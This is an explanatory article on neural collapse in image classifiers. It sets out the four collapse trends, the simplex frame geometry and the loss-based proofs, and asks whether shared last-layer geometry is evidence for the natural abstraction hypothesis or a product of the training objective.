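# Neural collapse: does the shared last-layer geometry of classifiers reflect the world or the training objective?

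## What does a classifier learn, and what would a natural abstraction be?

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears late in the training of neural networks that sort images into classes. Inside such a network, the training images of each class end up at nearly one point, and the points for the different classes end up equally far apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, gave the pattern its name after finding it in three families of network and seven standard collections of images. (The similar term "model collapse" refers to something else, the decay of generative models that learn from their own output, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out.)

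The networks had different designs and were trained on different images, but they developed much the same geometry. They may all have learned something about the world that any competent learner would learn, or the geometry may come from training them all in the same way. The answer matters to researchers who ask whether artificial systems will come to share human concepts, because some of them count agreement between networks as evidence that certain concepts are natural.

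### A classifier for ten kinds of photograph

CIFAR-10, one of those seven collections, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and lorries. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one of the ten class names.

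A neural network computes this function in stages, called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, sums the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The weights start random, and training adjusts them.

The list that comes out just before the final step makes up the photograph's last-layer features. It typically has several hundred entries, so one can picture each photograph as a point in a space of several hundred dimensions. The average of the points for all the training photographs of dogs is the class mean for dogs. The final step is a linear classifier, which has one weight vector $w_c$ and one constant $b_c$ for each class $c$. For a photograph with features $h$ it computes ten scores,

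$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c,$$

and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. The regions in which the different classes win have flat boundaries, so this last step cannot tell dogs from cats if the two are tangled together in feature space. The earlier layers have to pull them apart first.

Each training photograph has a one-hot label, a list of ten numbers with a 1 in the place of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. The label for "dog" is as far from the label for "cat" as from the label for "ship", so any information that dogs look more like cats than like ships has to come from the pixels.

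Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the scores fit the label. The softmax function turns the ten scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, and the loss for a photograph of class $y$ is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Training makes many small changes to the weights to lower the total of this quantity over the training photographs, a procedure called gradient descent. One pass through all the photographs is called an epoch.

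### Training after the last mistake

The training error is the share of training photographs that the network puts in the wrong class. It can reach zero while the loss is still well above zero. Suppose that, for a photograph of a dog, the score for "dog" exceeds each of the other nine scores by the same amount $m$. The loss on that photograph is then $\log(1 + 9e^{-m})$. Any positive lead makes the answer correct, but the loss is 0.80 at a lead of 2, 0.06 at a lead of 5 and 0.0004 at a lead of 10. The loss never reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it even after every photograph is classified correctly.

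*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) works out where this process leads in a simple case, a linear classifier on fixed features that it can separate without error, with no term in the objective besides the loss. Doubling all the weights doubles every lead, which lowers the loss without changing any decision, so the weights grow without limit. Their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, the one that leaves the widest gap between classes, because once the weights are large, the examples nearest the boundary account for almost all of the remaining loss. After $t$ steps the loss has shrunk roughly like $1/t$, but the distance to the final direction has shrunk only like $1/\log t$, so a classifier can go on changing long after its loss looks negligible.

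The same paper reports results for a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 400 and 2,000, its training error fell from 0.07% to zero and its training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.0001. Its error on photographs outside the training set fell only from 9.1% to 8.92%.

Papyan and colleagues also report mostly small gains. In 18 of their 21 combinations of network and image collection, accuracy on new images was higher at the end of training than when the training error reached zero, and the median change over all 21 was about a third of a percentage point. In the other three, accuracy fell by as much as 2.7 points. They chose each network's learning rate (the size of its training steps) by its error on test images in the last epoch, which biases the comparison somewhat towards late training.

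Practitioners usually add weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Because the penalty rises as the weights grow, the sum of loss and penalty is smallest at finite weights. Papyan and colleagues used weight decay throughout, whereas Soudry and colleagues left it out. More importantly here, a deep network's features change during training, unlike those in the simple case. Every layer keeps changing after the network classifies all the training photographs correctly, and the points in feature space shift as a result. The period when the error is about zero and the loss is still falling is the terminal phase, and most of what follows concerns how the points become arranged during it.

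### The natural abstraction hypothesis

By the final step, the network has replaced 3,072 pixel values with a much shorter summary. People also summarise when they say "dog" and leave out the position of every hair. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth (2021) set out the idea that such summaries are far from arbitrary and divided it into three claims.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is all one needs to predict the rest of the gearbox. A resistor also contains many moving molecules, but it affects the rest of the circuit only through the relation between its voltage and current. Noise and chaos wipe out the other details before they can affect anything far away.

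Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners, including brains and artificial networks, come to use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth was interested in the hypothesis because of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the particles that make them up. If machines reliably learned the same concepts as people, it would be much easier to express human wishes in a machine's terms. Wentworth treated abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims, and convergence as closer to a mathematical one, to be settled by theorems with experiments as a guide. He wrote that the tools for testing any of the three did not yet exist.

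### Natural latents

Convergence is the claim that bears on neural collapse, and it faces an old difficulty, which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known: two models can make exactly the same predictions while their internal workings have nothing in common. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked under what conditions one can rule this out. They consider two observable parts of a system, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a latent variable $\Lambda$, which is a quantity that a model uses to explain the observations without observing it directly. A natural latent is a $\Lambda$ that meets two conditions:

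- Mediation: given the value of $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent, so that $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$. In realistic cases this holds only approximately, and the entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_j)$, the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after one has seen part $j$, is small.

Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. A measurement in either of two chunks of the gas, some distance apart, gives the temperature, so temperature satisfies redundancy. Given the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one chunk carry practically no further information about those in the other, so temperature also satisfies mediation.

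Variables that meet only one of the conditions are easy to find. An observer can tell from either chunk whether the temperature is above 50 °C, an example from *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), but knowing this leaves the chunks dependent, since a very hot chunk still suggests a very hot neighbour. A full record of every molecule in the left-hand chunk mediates trivially, because it contains everything about that chunk, but nobody could recover it from the right-hand one.

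Suppose that two agents make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each has a latent that mediates between them. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent's latent is natural, it is a function of the other agent's latent, even if that one is not natural. The other agent's latent must contain all the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, because otherwise they would not be independent given it. A natural latent can be recovered from either $X_1$ or $X_2$, so it consists entirely of shared information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee, and that both results tolerate small errors in the conditions.

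The theorem identifies which variables an agent could safely use if it wanted others to be able to translate them. The paper has only an informal argument that real learners settle on natural latents: a system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to keep the smallest variable that mediates, which is the natural latent where one exists.

Everyday categories may fit the same scheme. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) treats the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between individual dogs. A network that maps every training photograph of a dog to one point might seem to have learned this kind of summary.

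### Two explanations of agreement

Wentworth proposed testing convergence directly by training learners in a simulated environment whose abstractions the experimenter already knows. Nobody knows the abstractions in advance for photographs of the real world, so researchers compare networks with one another instead. If two networks with different designs and different random starting weights have features that arrange the photographs similarly, something common to both must have produced the similarity, and the world shown in the photographs is an obvious candidate.

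Wentworth and Lorell reason along these lines. They cite the success of merging and grafting networks, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues, as signs that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. That study introduced the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that representations become more similar as networks grow, which suggests that they are converging to a shared statistical model of reality.

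This inference has a gap. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates the hypothesis that representations have a common structure from the hypothesis that this structure accurately represents the world. Evidence for the first is not yet evidence for the second, because the world may not be all that the networks have in common. In the ten-class example, they also share one-hot labels, cross-entropy loss and usually some weight decay. If these alone determine where the class means go, networks will agree in the last layer whatever the photographs contain, and their agreement will not be evidence about the world.

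The 2026 paper *From Plato to Aristotle* makes the general claim that the training procedure and the objective determine which tests of similarity independently trained models reliably pass. For example, it proves that the training procedure determines whether distances between represented inputs agree across runs of a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input using only linear maps.

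A shared objective cannot explain similarities between models trained on different objectives. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) states it, extends to such models, and to models with different architectures and datasets. But the same paper notes that the trend for better models to be more alike appears under only one measure of similarity, which compares each input's nearest neighbours in the two models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that part of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation.

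Last-layer agreement between classifiers is a narrower case and easier to investigate, since an experimenter can change the photographs and the labels separately. If the geometry reflects what is in the photographs, it should change when they change. If it comes from the labels and the loss, it should stay the same for any photographs the network can fit, and change when the labels or the loss change. The labels are themselves partly a product of the world, because people sorted the photographs into dogs and ships after already recognising these as different kinds of thing. But a one-hot label gives the network only the class each photograph was sorted into.

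## What is neural collapse, and how was it found?

Neural collapse consists of four trends, NC1 to NC4. NC1 and NC2 concern the last-layer features, NC3 the weights of the final classifier, and NC4 the classifier's decisions. Papyan and colleagues defined all four in terms of a few averages.

Take $C$ classes with equally many training images in each, and write $h_{i,c}$ for the last-layer features of the $i$-th image of class $c$. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean of class $c$ and $\mu_G$ the global mean, the average over all training images. The difference $m_c = \mu_c - \mu_G$ is the centred class mean, an arrow from the middle of the whole cloud of points to the middle of one class. Two covariance matrices describe how the points scatter:

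$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \operatorname{Ave}_{c}\; m_c m_c^\top.$$

The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ measures the spread of images around their own class mean. The between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ measures the spread of the class means around the global mean.

### The four trends

- NC1, variability collapse: $\Sigma_W \to 0$. The features of every training image move to the mean of its class, so all the training photographs of dogs end up with the same features.
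- NC2, convergence to a simplex frame: the centred class means become equally long, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$.
- NC3, self-duality: $W^\top/\|W\|_F - M/\|M\|_F \to 0$. Here $W$ has the weight vectors $w_c$ as its rows, $M$ has the centred class means $m_c$ as its columns, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each weight vector becomes a multiple of its class mean, with the same multiple for every class.
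- NC4, nearest-mean decisions: $\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot h + b_c) \to \arg\min_c \|h-\mu_c\|$. The class with the highest score becomes the class whose mean is closest to the features.

Nothing in a network's design requires NC3. Training adjusts the weights directly, whereas the class means come from running thousands of images through all the earlier layers and averaging the results.

If a network collapsed completely, no two classes would be easier to confuse than any other two. The mean for dogs would be exactly as far from the mean for cats as from the mean for ships. Even if earlier layers placed dogs near cats, that similarity would be absent from the last-layer class means.

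### The simplex frame

With two classes, the centred means point in opposite directions, at a cosine of −1. With three, they point from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners, 120° apart, at a cosine of −1/2. With four, they point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, about 109.5° apart, at a cosine of −1/3. Each further class adds one dimension, so the means of $C$ classes span $C-1$ dimensions. For ten classes, the cosine is −1/9, or about −0.11, and the angle is 96.4°. For 1,000 classes, the cosine is −1/999 and the angle is 90.06°.

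Equal angles cannot be wider than this. Suppose $C$ arrows have length 1 and every pair has cosine $\kappa$. The squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)\kappa$, which cannot be negative, so $\kappa$ is at least $-1/(C-1)$. It equals that value exactly when the arrows sum to zero. With balanced classes, subtracting the global mean makes the class means sum to zero. If these centred means also have equal lengths and equal angles, the angles must be the widest possible, so the empirical finding in NC2 is that the lengths and angles are equal.

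Papyan and colleagues write the frame as a matrix with one column per class:

$$M = \alpha\, U M^\star, \qquad M^\star = \sqrt{\tfrac{C}{C-1}}\left(I - \tfrac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size, and $U$ places the frame in feature space without changing any lengths or angles. For three classes, the columns of $M^\star$ are multiples of (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). The columns of the identity matrix $I$ are the one-hot labels, and the term after it subtracts their average. The simplex frame therefore has the same shape as the centred and rescaled labels.

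The full name, simplex equiangular tight frame, comes from frame theory, a branch of mathematics used in signal transmission. "Equiangular" refers to the equal angles, and "tight" means that the vectors spread equally in every direction of the space they span. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, relate the frame to the Welch bound. By this theorem, the largest absolute cosine between any two of $C$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions is at least $\sqrt{(C-d)/(d(C-1))}$, and only equiangular tight frames attain this minimum. When $d = C-1$, the bound is $1/(C-1)$, which is the absolute cosine between any two vectors of the simplex.

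A simplex of $C$ classes needs at least $C-1$ feature dimensions. For networks with fewer, Gao and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of training, that the classes spread out until the closest pair is as far apart as possible. Four classes in a plane would form a square, in which neighbours are closer than opposite corners.

### The experiments of 2020

The seven image datasets Papyan and colleagues used were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The three network families, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, differ mainly in how their layers connect. In a VGG network each layer feeds only the next, while ResNet and DenseNet add shortcuts past some layers. The networks had between 11 and 250 layers.

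They trained each architecture at 25 learning rates on each of the six smaller datasets and at 10 on ImageNet, for a total of 480 networks. The published curves show 21 of these, one for each pairing of dataset and architecture. Training lasted 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the others, with cross-entropy loss, weight decay and two tenfold cuts in the learning rate.

Several of their choices made a clean result more likely. They discarded images from MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet until all classes in each dataset were the same size, which left 600 images per class for ImageNet. They removed dropout, which switches off random units during training, and did not use data augmentation, the common practice of training on shifted or mirrored copies of the images. Rupa (2026) also omitted augmentation in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, arguing that it inflates the variation within classes and suppresses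 NC1. The curves therefore come from favourable conditions, though these were the same for digits, clothing and animals.

At intervals during training, Papyan and colleagues saved each network and computed six quantities, all of which are zero at full collapse:

- For equal lengths, the standard deviation of the lengths of the centred class means, divided by their average length. They computed the same ratio for the weight vectors.
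- For equal angles, the standard deviation of the cosines over all pairs of classes, again for both means and weights.
- For the widest angle, the average over pairs of $|\cos(m_c, m_{c'}) + 1/(C-1)|$, and its counterpart for the weights.
- For NC3, the squared distance between $W^\top/\|W\|_F$ and $M/\|M\|_F$. It would be 2 if the weights and the means were unrelated.
- For NC1, $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger)/C$.
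- For NC4, the share of test images on which the network's answer differs from that of the nearest-mean rule, with the means taken from the training images.

The NC1 quantity compares $\Sigma_W$ with $\Sigma_B$ because the size of $\Sigma_W$ alone depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying all features by ten makes $\Sigma_W$ a hundred times larger without changing how well the classes separate. The pseudoinverse $\Sigma_B^\dagger$ inverts $\Sigma_B$ in the directions in which the class means differ and is zero in all others. Multiplying $\Sigma_W$ by $\Sigma_B^\dagger$ and taking the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) adds up, over those directions, the variance within classes relative to the variance between them. The result is a noise-to-signal ratio that does not depend on the scale of the features. Variation within classes does not count toward the metric in directions where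 the class means are the same, so the metric could reach zero while some of that variation remained.

For ten classes whose means lie at the corners of a simplex, a value of 0.05 means that an image's typical distance from its class mean, measured in the directions along which the class means differ, is still about 24% of the distance from the class mean to the global mean.

All six quantities fell during training and kept falling after the training error was almost zero. Papyan and colleagues placed the start of the terminal phase at 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% for ImageNet) because some of the datasets contain mislabelled images that a network may never fit. Features collapse much more slowly on new images, according to AIhub's interview with researchers in the field, *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022).

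The angle measurements are weaker evidence of neural collapse for ImageNet than for the smaller datasets. Independent random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with cosines typically about 0.02 from zero, so a cosine close to −1/999, the predicted value for 1,000 classes, does not by itself distinguish collapse from chance. With ten classes, the predicted cosine is about −0.11, which is much easier to distinguish from zero.

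### Accuracy and robustness

Test accuracy rose slightly for most networks during the terminal phase, with a median change of 0.35 percentage points and a mean of 0.50. Three large gains account for most of the mean: DenseNet on STL-10 went from 67.79% to 70.81%, and VGG gained almost as much on STL-10 and on ImageNet. The other 18 networks gained only about 0.1 points on average. Two of the three networks trained on ImageNet, the hardest dataset, lost accuracy while their features were collapsing: ResNet fell from 65.41% to 64.45% and DenseNet from 65.04% to 62.38%. The only other loss was DenseNet on CIFAR-100, which fell from 77.19% to 76.56%.

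Papyan and colleagues also measured robustness against adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. For each network, they took 100 test images, used DeepFool to search for the smallest alteration that changed the network's classification, and divided its size by the size of the image. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245. Since the mean is about ten times the median, a few networks must have improved far more than the rest.

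Each comparison is between a network early in the terminal phase and the same network later on. The comparisons do not include networks that trained for as long without collapsing, so they cannot show that collapse caused the improvements.

### Why two of the trends follow from the other two

Papyan and colleagues prove that once the features satisfy NC1 and NC2 exactly, the best linear classifier for them must satisfy NC3 and NC4. The simpler of their two proofs replaces cross-entropy with squared error, the squared distance between the scores and the one-hot label. For fixed features, an older result by Webb and Lowe gives the weights that minimise this error:

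$$W = \tfrac{1}{C}\, M^\top (\Sigma_W + \Sigma_B)^\dagger.$$

$\Sigma_W$ is zero by NC1, and $\Sigma_B = MM^\top/C$, so the formula reduces to $W = M^\top(MM^\top)^\dagger$, which is the pseudoinverse $M^\dagger$. The class means in $M$ form a simplex frame, which spreads equally in all the directions it spans, so the pseudoinverse rescales those directions equally. This makes $M^\dagger$ equal to $M^\top$ multiplied by a positive number $a$. Since $W = aM^\top$, each weight vector is $a$ times its class mean, which is NC3.

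With the constants $b_c$ that Webb and Lowe's result also supplies, the score of class $c$ comes to $a\,m_c\cdot(h-\mu_G) + 1/C$. Compare this with the squared distance from the features to the class mean:

$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = \|h-\mu_G\|^2 - 2\,m_c\cdot(h-\mu_G) + \|m_c\|^2.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and so is the last term, because of NC2. Only the middle term varies, and it is smallest for the class with the highest score. The classifier therefore selects the class with the nearest mean, which is NC4.

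The other proof, for cross-entropy, starts from Soudry and colleagues' result that gradient descent on fixed, separable features approaches the maximum-margin classifier. With collapsed features, that classifier has the smallest weights for which $(w_c - w_{c'})\cdot m_c \ge 1$ for every pair of classes. Papyan and colleagues average these conditions into a single looser one and solve the easier problem. The solution has weights proportional to the class means and also meets all the original conditions.

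Both proofs assume collapsed features. Any well-trained final layer on top of such features should show NC3 and NC4, so these two properties add little independent evidence. An explanation of neural collapse has to account for why the images of a class gather at one point (NC1) and why the loss favours equal spacing between the points (NC2).

### How far networks collapse

The definitions describe a limit, but real training stops after finitely many epochs, usually with a very small learning rate. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, observe that the metrics then typically level off at small values above zero, and that there is no rigorous criterion for deciding whether a network has collapsed. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, give one reason why exact collapse is rare in practice.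 The last layers receive features that may be far from collapsed, and they can change those features only to a limited extent.

*Topological Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, 2026) gives recent figures, averaged over ten runs, for plain networks with six hidden layers trained for 300 epochs using squared error. Its NC1 is the trace quantity described above. Its NC2 is the distance between the table of cosines of the class means and that of a perfect simplex, after rescaling both tables to the same size.

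| Collection | NC1, before training | NC1, terminal phase | NC2, before training | NC2, terminal phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 | 0.004 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.85 | 0.002 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 | 0.034 | 1.01 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 | 0.0013 | 1.27 | 0.19 |

The variation within classes shrank at least 300-fold, but the distance from a simplex shrank less than sevenfold. In these networks, images of the same class lay almost on top of one another, while the spacing between classes was still visibly uneven. That unevenness could carry some information about which classes look alike.

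Other set-ups collapse less. Rupa measured NC1 as $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$, the average squared distance of images from their class mean divided by the average squared length of the centred means. With cross-entropy alone, this ratio stayed above 0.076 for 600 epochs, although training accuracy had reached 100% by epoch 10. The square root of 0.076 is about 0.28, so images were still typically more than a quarter as far from their class mean as the class mean was from the centre. Rupa switched to squared error after 200 epochs to obtain stronger collapse. Rupa counted most networks as collapsed once the ratio fell below 0.01, but used 0.05 for shallow networks and some with other nonlinear functions, because their ratios never fell much lower. Whether a network counts as collapsed therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of threshold.

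The optimiser, the rule that turns the slope of the loss into weight changes, also matters. Zhao and colleagues trained more than 3,900 networks with different optimisers and settings. In one comparison on Fashion-MNIST, the final NC1 was 0.05 with ordinary gradient descent and 0.04 with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. It was 0.20 with AdamW, which differs from Adam only in how it applies weight decay. All these networks reached a training error of about zero.

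Zhao and colleagues add a simple check on such results. The centred class means sum to zero, so if the weight vectors are proportional to them, the weight vectors must sum to zero too. The squared length of the weight vectors' sum, divided by the number of classes, fell to 0.0002 with gradient descent. With AdamW it grew during training and ended at 5.33, so NC2 and NC3 cannot both hold in that run. Two of their other runs differed only in momentum (how much each step continues the previous ones) and reached almost the same training loss, but ended with clearly different degrees of collapse, so a low loss is not enough to predict the geometry.

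*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* raises a broader doubt, citing earlier work as evidence that neither deep networks nor the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area of the brain, supports the hypothesis that each class shrinks to a single point. The measurements above also count against complete collapse, since substantial variation within classes often remains. But this objection does not contradict the trend that Papyan and colleagues measured on training images, and the brain differs from those networks in that it is not trained on one-hot labels for hundreds of epochs.

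### The same shape in different positions

Networks that collapse come to share a shape, but its orientation and overall size in feature space can differ. Rotating all the features and weight vectors together leaves every score unchanged, so the mean for dogs can point in unrelated directions in two networks that behave identically. At full collapse, the two networks would have the same relative distances between class means, which depend only on the number of classes.

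MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 all have ten classes. If networks trained on all five collapsed completely, their class means would form the same shape. With a suitable rotation and rescaling, the means for the ten digits would match the means for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, no matter which digit was paired with which animal or vehicle.

The position of the frame may still affect performance. Gao and colleagues compared models whose frames differed only by a rotation or by which class occupied which corner. The models performed equally well on the training set but very differently on new images. Gao and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the effect of swapping corners but leave the effect of rotation as an open question.

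## Why does the loss alone favour a simplex?

To find out how much of the last-layer geometry comes from the labels and the loss, we can take the images out of the training problem and work out which arrangement of features gives the lowest loss. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) proposed the unconstrained features model, which does this, in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*.

### A training problem without images

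In a real network, the features of the $i$-th image of class $c$ are $h_{i,c} = \phi_\theta(x_{i,c})$, where $x_{i,c}$ is the list of pixel values and $\theta$ stands for the weights of all the layers before the last. Training adjusts $\theta$, and a change in $\theta$ that moves the features of one image usually moves those of others too. In the unconstrained features model, training adjusts each vector $h_{i,c}$ directly and independently of the rest. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, write the problem for $C$ classes of $n$ images each as

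$$\min_{W,H,b}\; \frac{1}{Cn}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(Wh_{i,c}+b,\;y_c) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2.$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $y_c$ is the one-hot label of class $c$, the columns of $H$ are the feature vectors, and the three constants $\lambda$ set the strength of weight decay. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a network with 512 features, $H$ alone contains 25.6 million free variables.

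The image $x$ does not appear in this problem. Replacing every photograph with noise would leave the problem unchanged, as long as the number of classes and the number of images per class stayed the same. The arrangement that solves it therefore cannot contain information about what dogs or ships look like.

The usual justification for the model is that modern networks have enough weights to place their training images almost anywhere in feature space. Mixon and colleagues need only assume that no two training images are identical. They point out that their model cannot classify new images, because it assigns features only to the training set. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Neural Collapse* (Buchannan, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lists "no input information" as a limitation of this approach.

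The model also penalises the features, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises the weights of every layer. Zhu and colleagues argue that the two are related, since small weights and bounded pixel values keep the features small. When they penalised only the last-layer features and the classifier in a ResNet18, neural collapse occurred much as it did with ordinary weight decay. Test accuracy fell from 99.60% to 99.57% on MNIST and from 78.42% to 77.92% on CIFAR-10.

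### The lowest possible loss

*Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Lu and Steinerberger, 2020) proved that if all weight and feature vectors have a fixed length, the simplex frame gives the lowest cross-entropy loss. That proof considered one feature vector per class. The version below allows $n$ images per class and uses the same inequalities in a slightly different form.

Let every weight vector $w_c$ have length $E_w$ and every feature vector length $E_h$, and leave out the constants $b_c$ for now. Some limit on length is necessary, because otherwise the loss could always fall further as the vectors grew. Write $\bar w$ for the average of the $C$ weight vectors. The loss on an image of class $c$ with features $h$ is

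$$\ell_c(h) = \log\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq c} e^{(w_k-w_c)\cdot h}\Big).$$

The first step uses Jensen's inequality: the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average. The exponential function is convex, so averaging over the $C-1$ wrong classes gives

$$\sum_{k\neq c} e^{(w_k-w_c)\cdot h} \;\ge\; (C-1)\exp\Big(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k\neq c}(w_k-w_c)\cdot h\Big) = (C-1)\exp\Big(-\frac{C}{C-1}(w_c-\bar w)\cdot h\Big).$$

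If the correct class has a given average lead over the wrong ones, the loss is lowest when it leads all of them by the same amount. Starting from equal leads, shrinking the lead over one wrong class raises the loss more than growing the lead over another by the same amount lowers it.

The second step applies Jensen's inequality again, this time to the average over all classes and images. The function $\log(1+(C-1)e^t)$ is convex in $t$, so

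$$\text{average loss} \;\ge\; \log\Big(1+(C-1)\exp\Big(-\frac{C}{C-1}A\Big)\Big), \qquad A=\frac{1}{Cn}\sum_{c,i}(w_c-\bar w)\cdot h_{i,c}.$$

The third step looks for the largest possible $A$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The mean squared distance of the weight vectors from their average is $E_w^2-\|\bar w\|^2$, so

$$A \;\le\; E_h\cdot\frac{1}{C}\sum_c\|w_c-\bar w\| \;\le\; E_h\sqrt{E_w^2-\|\bar w\|^2} \;\le\; E_wE_h.$$

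Putting the three steps together gives a lower bound that depends only on the number of classes and the two lengths:

$$\text{average loss} \;\ge\; \log\Big(1+(C-1)\exp\Big(-\frac{C\,E_wE_h}{C-1}\Big)\Big).$$

An arrangement reaches this bound only if every inequality above is an equality, which leaves very little freedom:

- In the third step, equality requires $\bar w=0$ and features that point in the same direction as the weight vector of their class. Since all features have length $E_h$, this means $h_{i,c}=(E_h/E_w)\,w_c$ for every image of class $c$. All images of a class then have the same features, which is NC1, and the class means align with the weights, which is NC3.
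- In the first step, equality requires the wrong classes to have equal scores. Each weight vector must therefore have the same dot product with all the others.

Vectors of equal length that sum to zero and have equal dot products form a simplex frame, which is NC2. The second step then also holds with equality. So the simplex is the only arrangement that reaches the bound. It exists whenever the features have at least $C-1$ dimensions.

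### Cats, dogs and ships

In a simple example with three classes, cat, dog and ship, the features lie in a plane, all vectors have length 1, and each class's features equal its weight vector. The simplex layout puts the classes at 0°, 120° and 240°. A layout closer to how people see these classes would put cats at 0°, dogs at 90° and ships at 225°, so that cats and dogs are 90° apart and ships are 135° from both.

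| Layout | Loss, cat | Loss, dog | Loss, ship | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 120°, 240° (simplex) | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.369 |
| 0°, 90°, 225° | 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.310 | 0.395 |

The second layout lowers the loss on ships but raises the average loss. For a photograph of a cat, each wrong class adds $e^{-m}$ inside the logarithm, where $m$ is the lead of "cat" over that class. In the simplex, both leads are 1.5, and the two terms add up to 0.223 + 0.223 = 0.446. In the second layout, the lead over "dog" falls to 1 and the lead over "ship" rises to 1.71. The "dog" term grows by more than the "ship" term shrinks, so the sum rises to 0.368 + 0.181 = 0.549.

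The loss treats all wrong answers alike, so placing cats closer to dogs than to ships does not lower the loss, even though cats look more like dogs. Choosing other weight vectors of length 1 would not lower the second layout's loss to 0.369 either, because only the simplex reaches that value.

The relative difference in loss grows with the scale of the vectors. If the product $E_wE_h$ is 10 instead of 1, the loss of the second layout is about 50 times that of the simplex, but the absolute difference shrinks from 0.026 to about 0.00003. A real network can only move features by changing weights in earlier layers, so such a small improvement could take a long time to have any effect, or other effects could outweigh it. The calculation shows which arrangement has the lowest loss, but not how closely a network will approach it.

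### Weight decay and the constants

Real training does not fix the length of each vector, but the same bound holds if $E_w$ and $E_h$ are root-mean-square lengths. Equality in the second step then forces the individual lengths to be equal. The simplex is therefore the best shape at every overall size, and weight decay only determines the size. The constants $b_c$ do not change the bound, because they cancel in the average over classes.

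Zhu and colleagues prove this result for their version of the model, with at least as many feature dimensions as classes. At every global minimum, the constants are all equal and

$$h_{i,c} = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_W}{\lambda_H\, n}}\; w_c,$$

with the weight vectors in a simplex frame. If the penalties are too strong, the frame shrinks to nothing. The bound above implies that this happens once $C\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H}$ reaches 1. Below that value, the frame has a positive size.

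In this solution the features average to zero, which is impossible in many real networks because their last hidden layer ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so no feature can be negative. Zhu and colleagues show that one can add the same vector to all the features and keep every score unchanged by adjusting the constants. The shifted features still form a simplex around their global mean, which is why the definition of NC2 subtracts that mean first.

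### Can training find the minimum?

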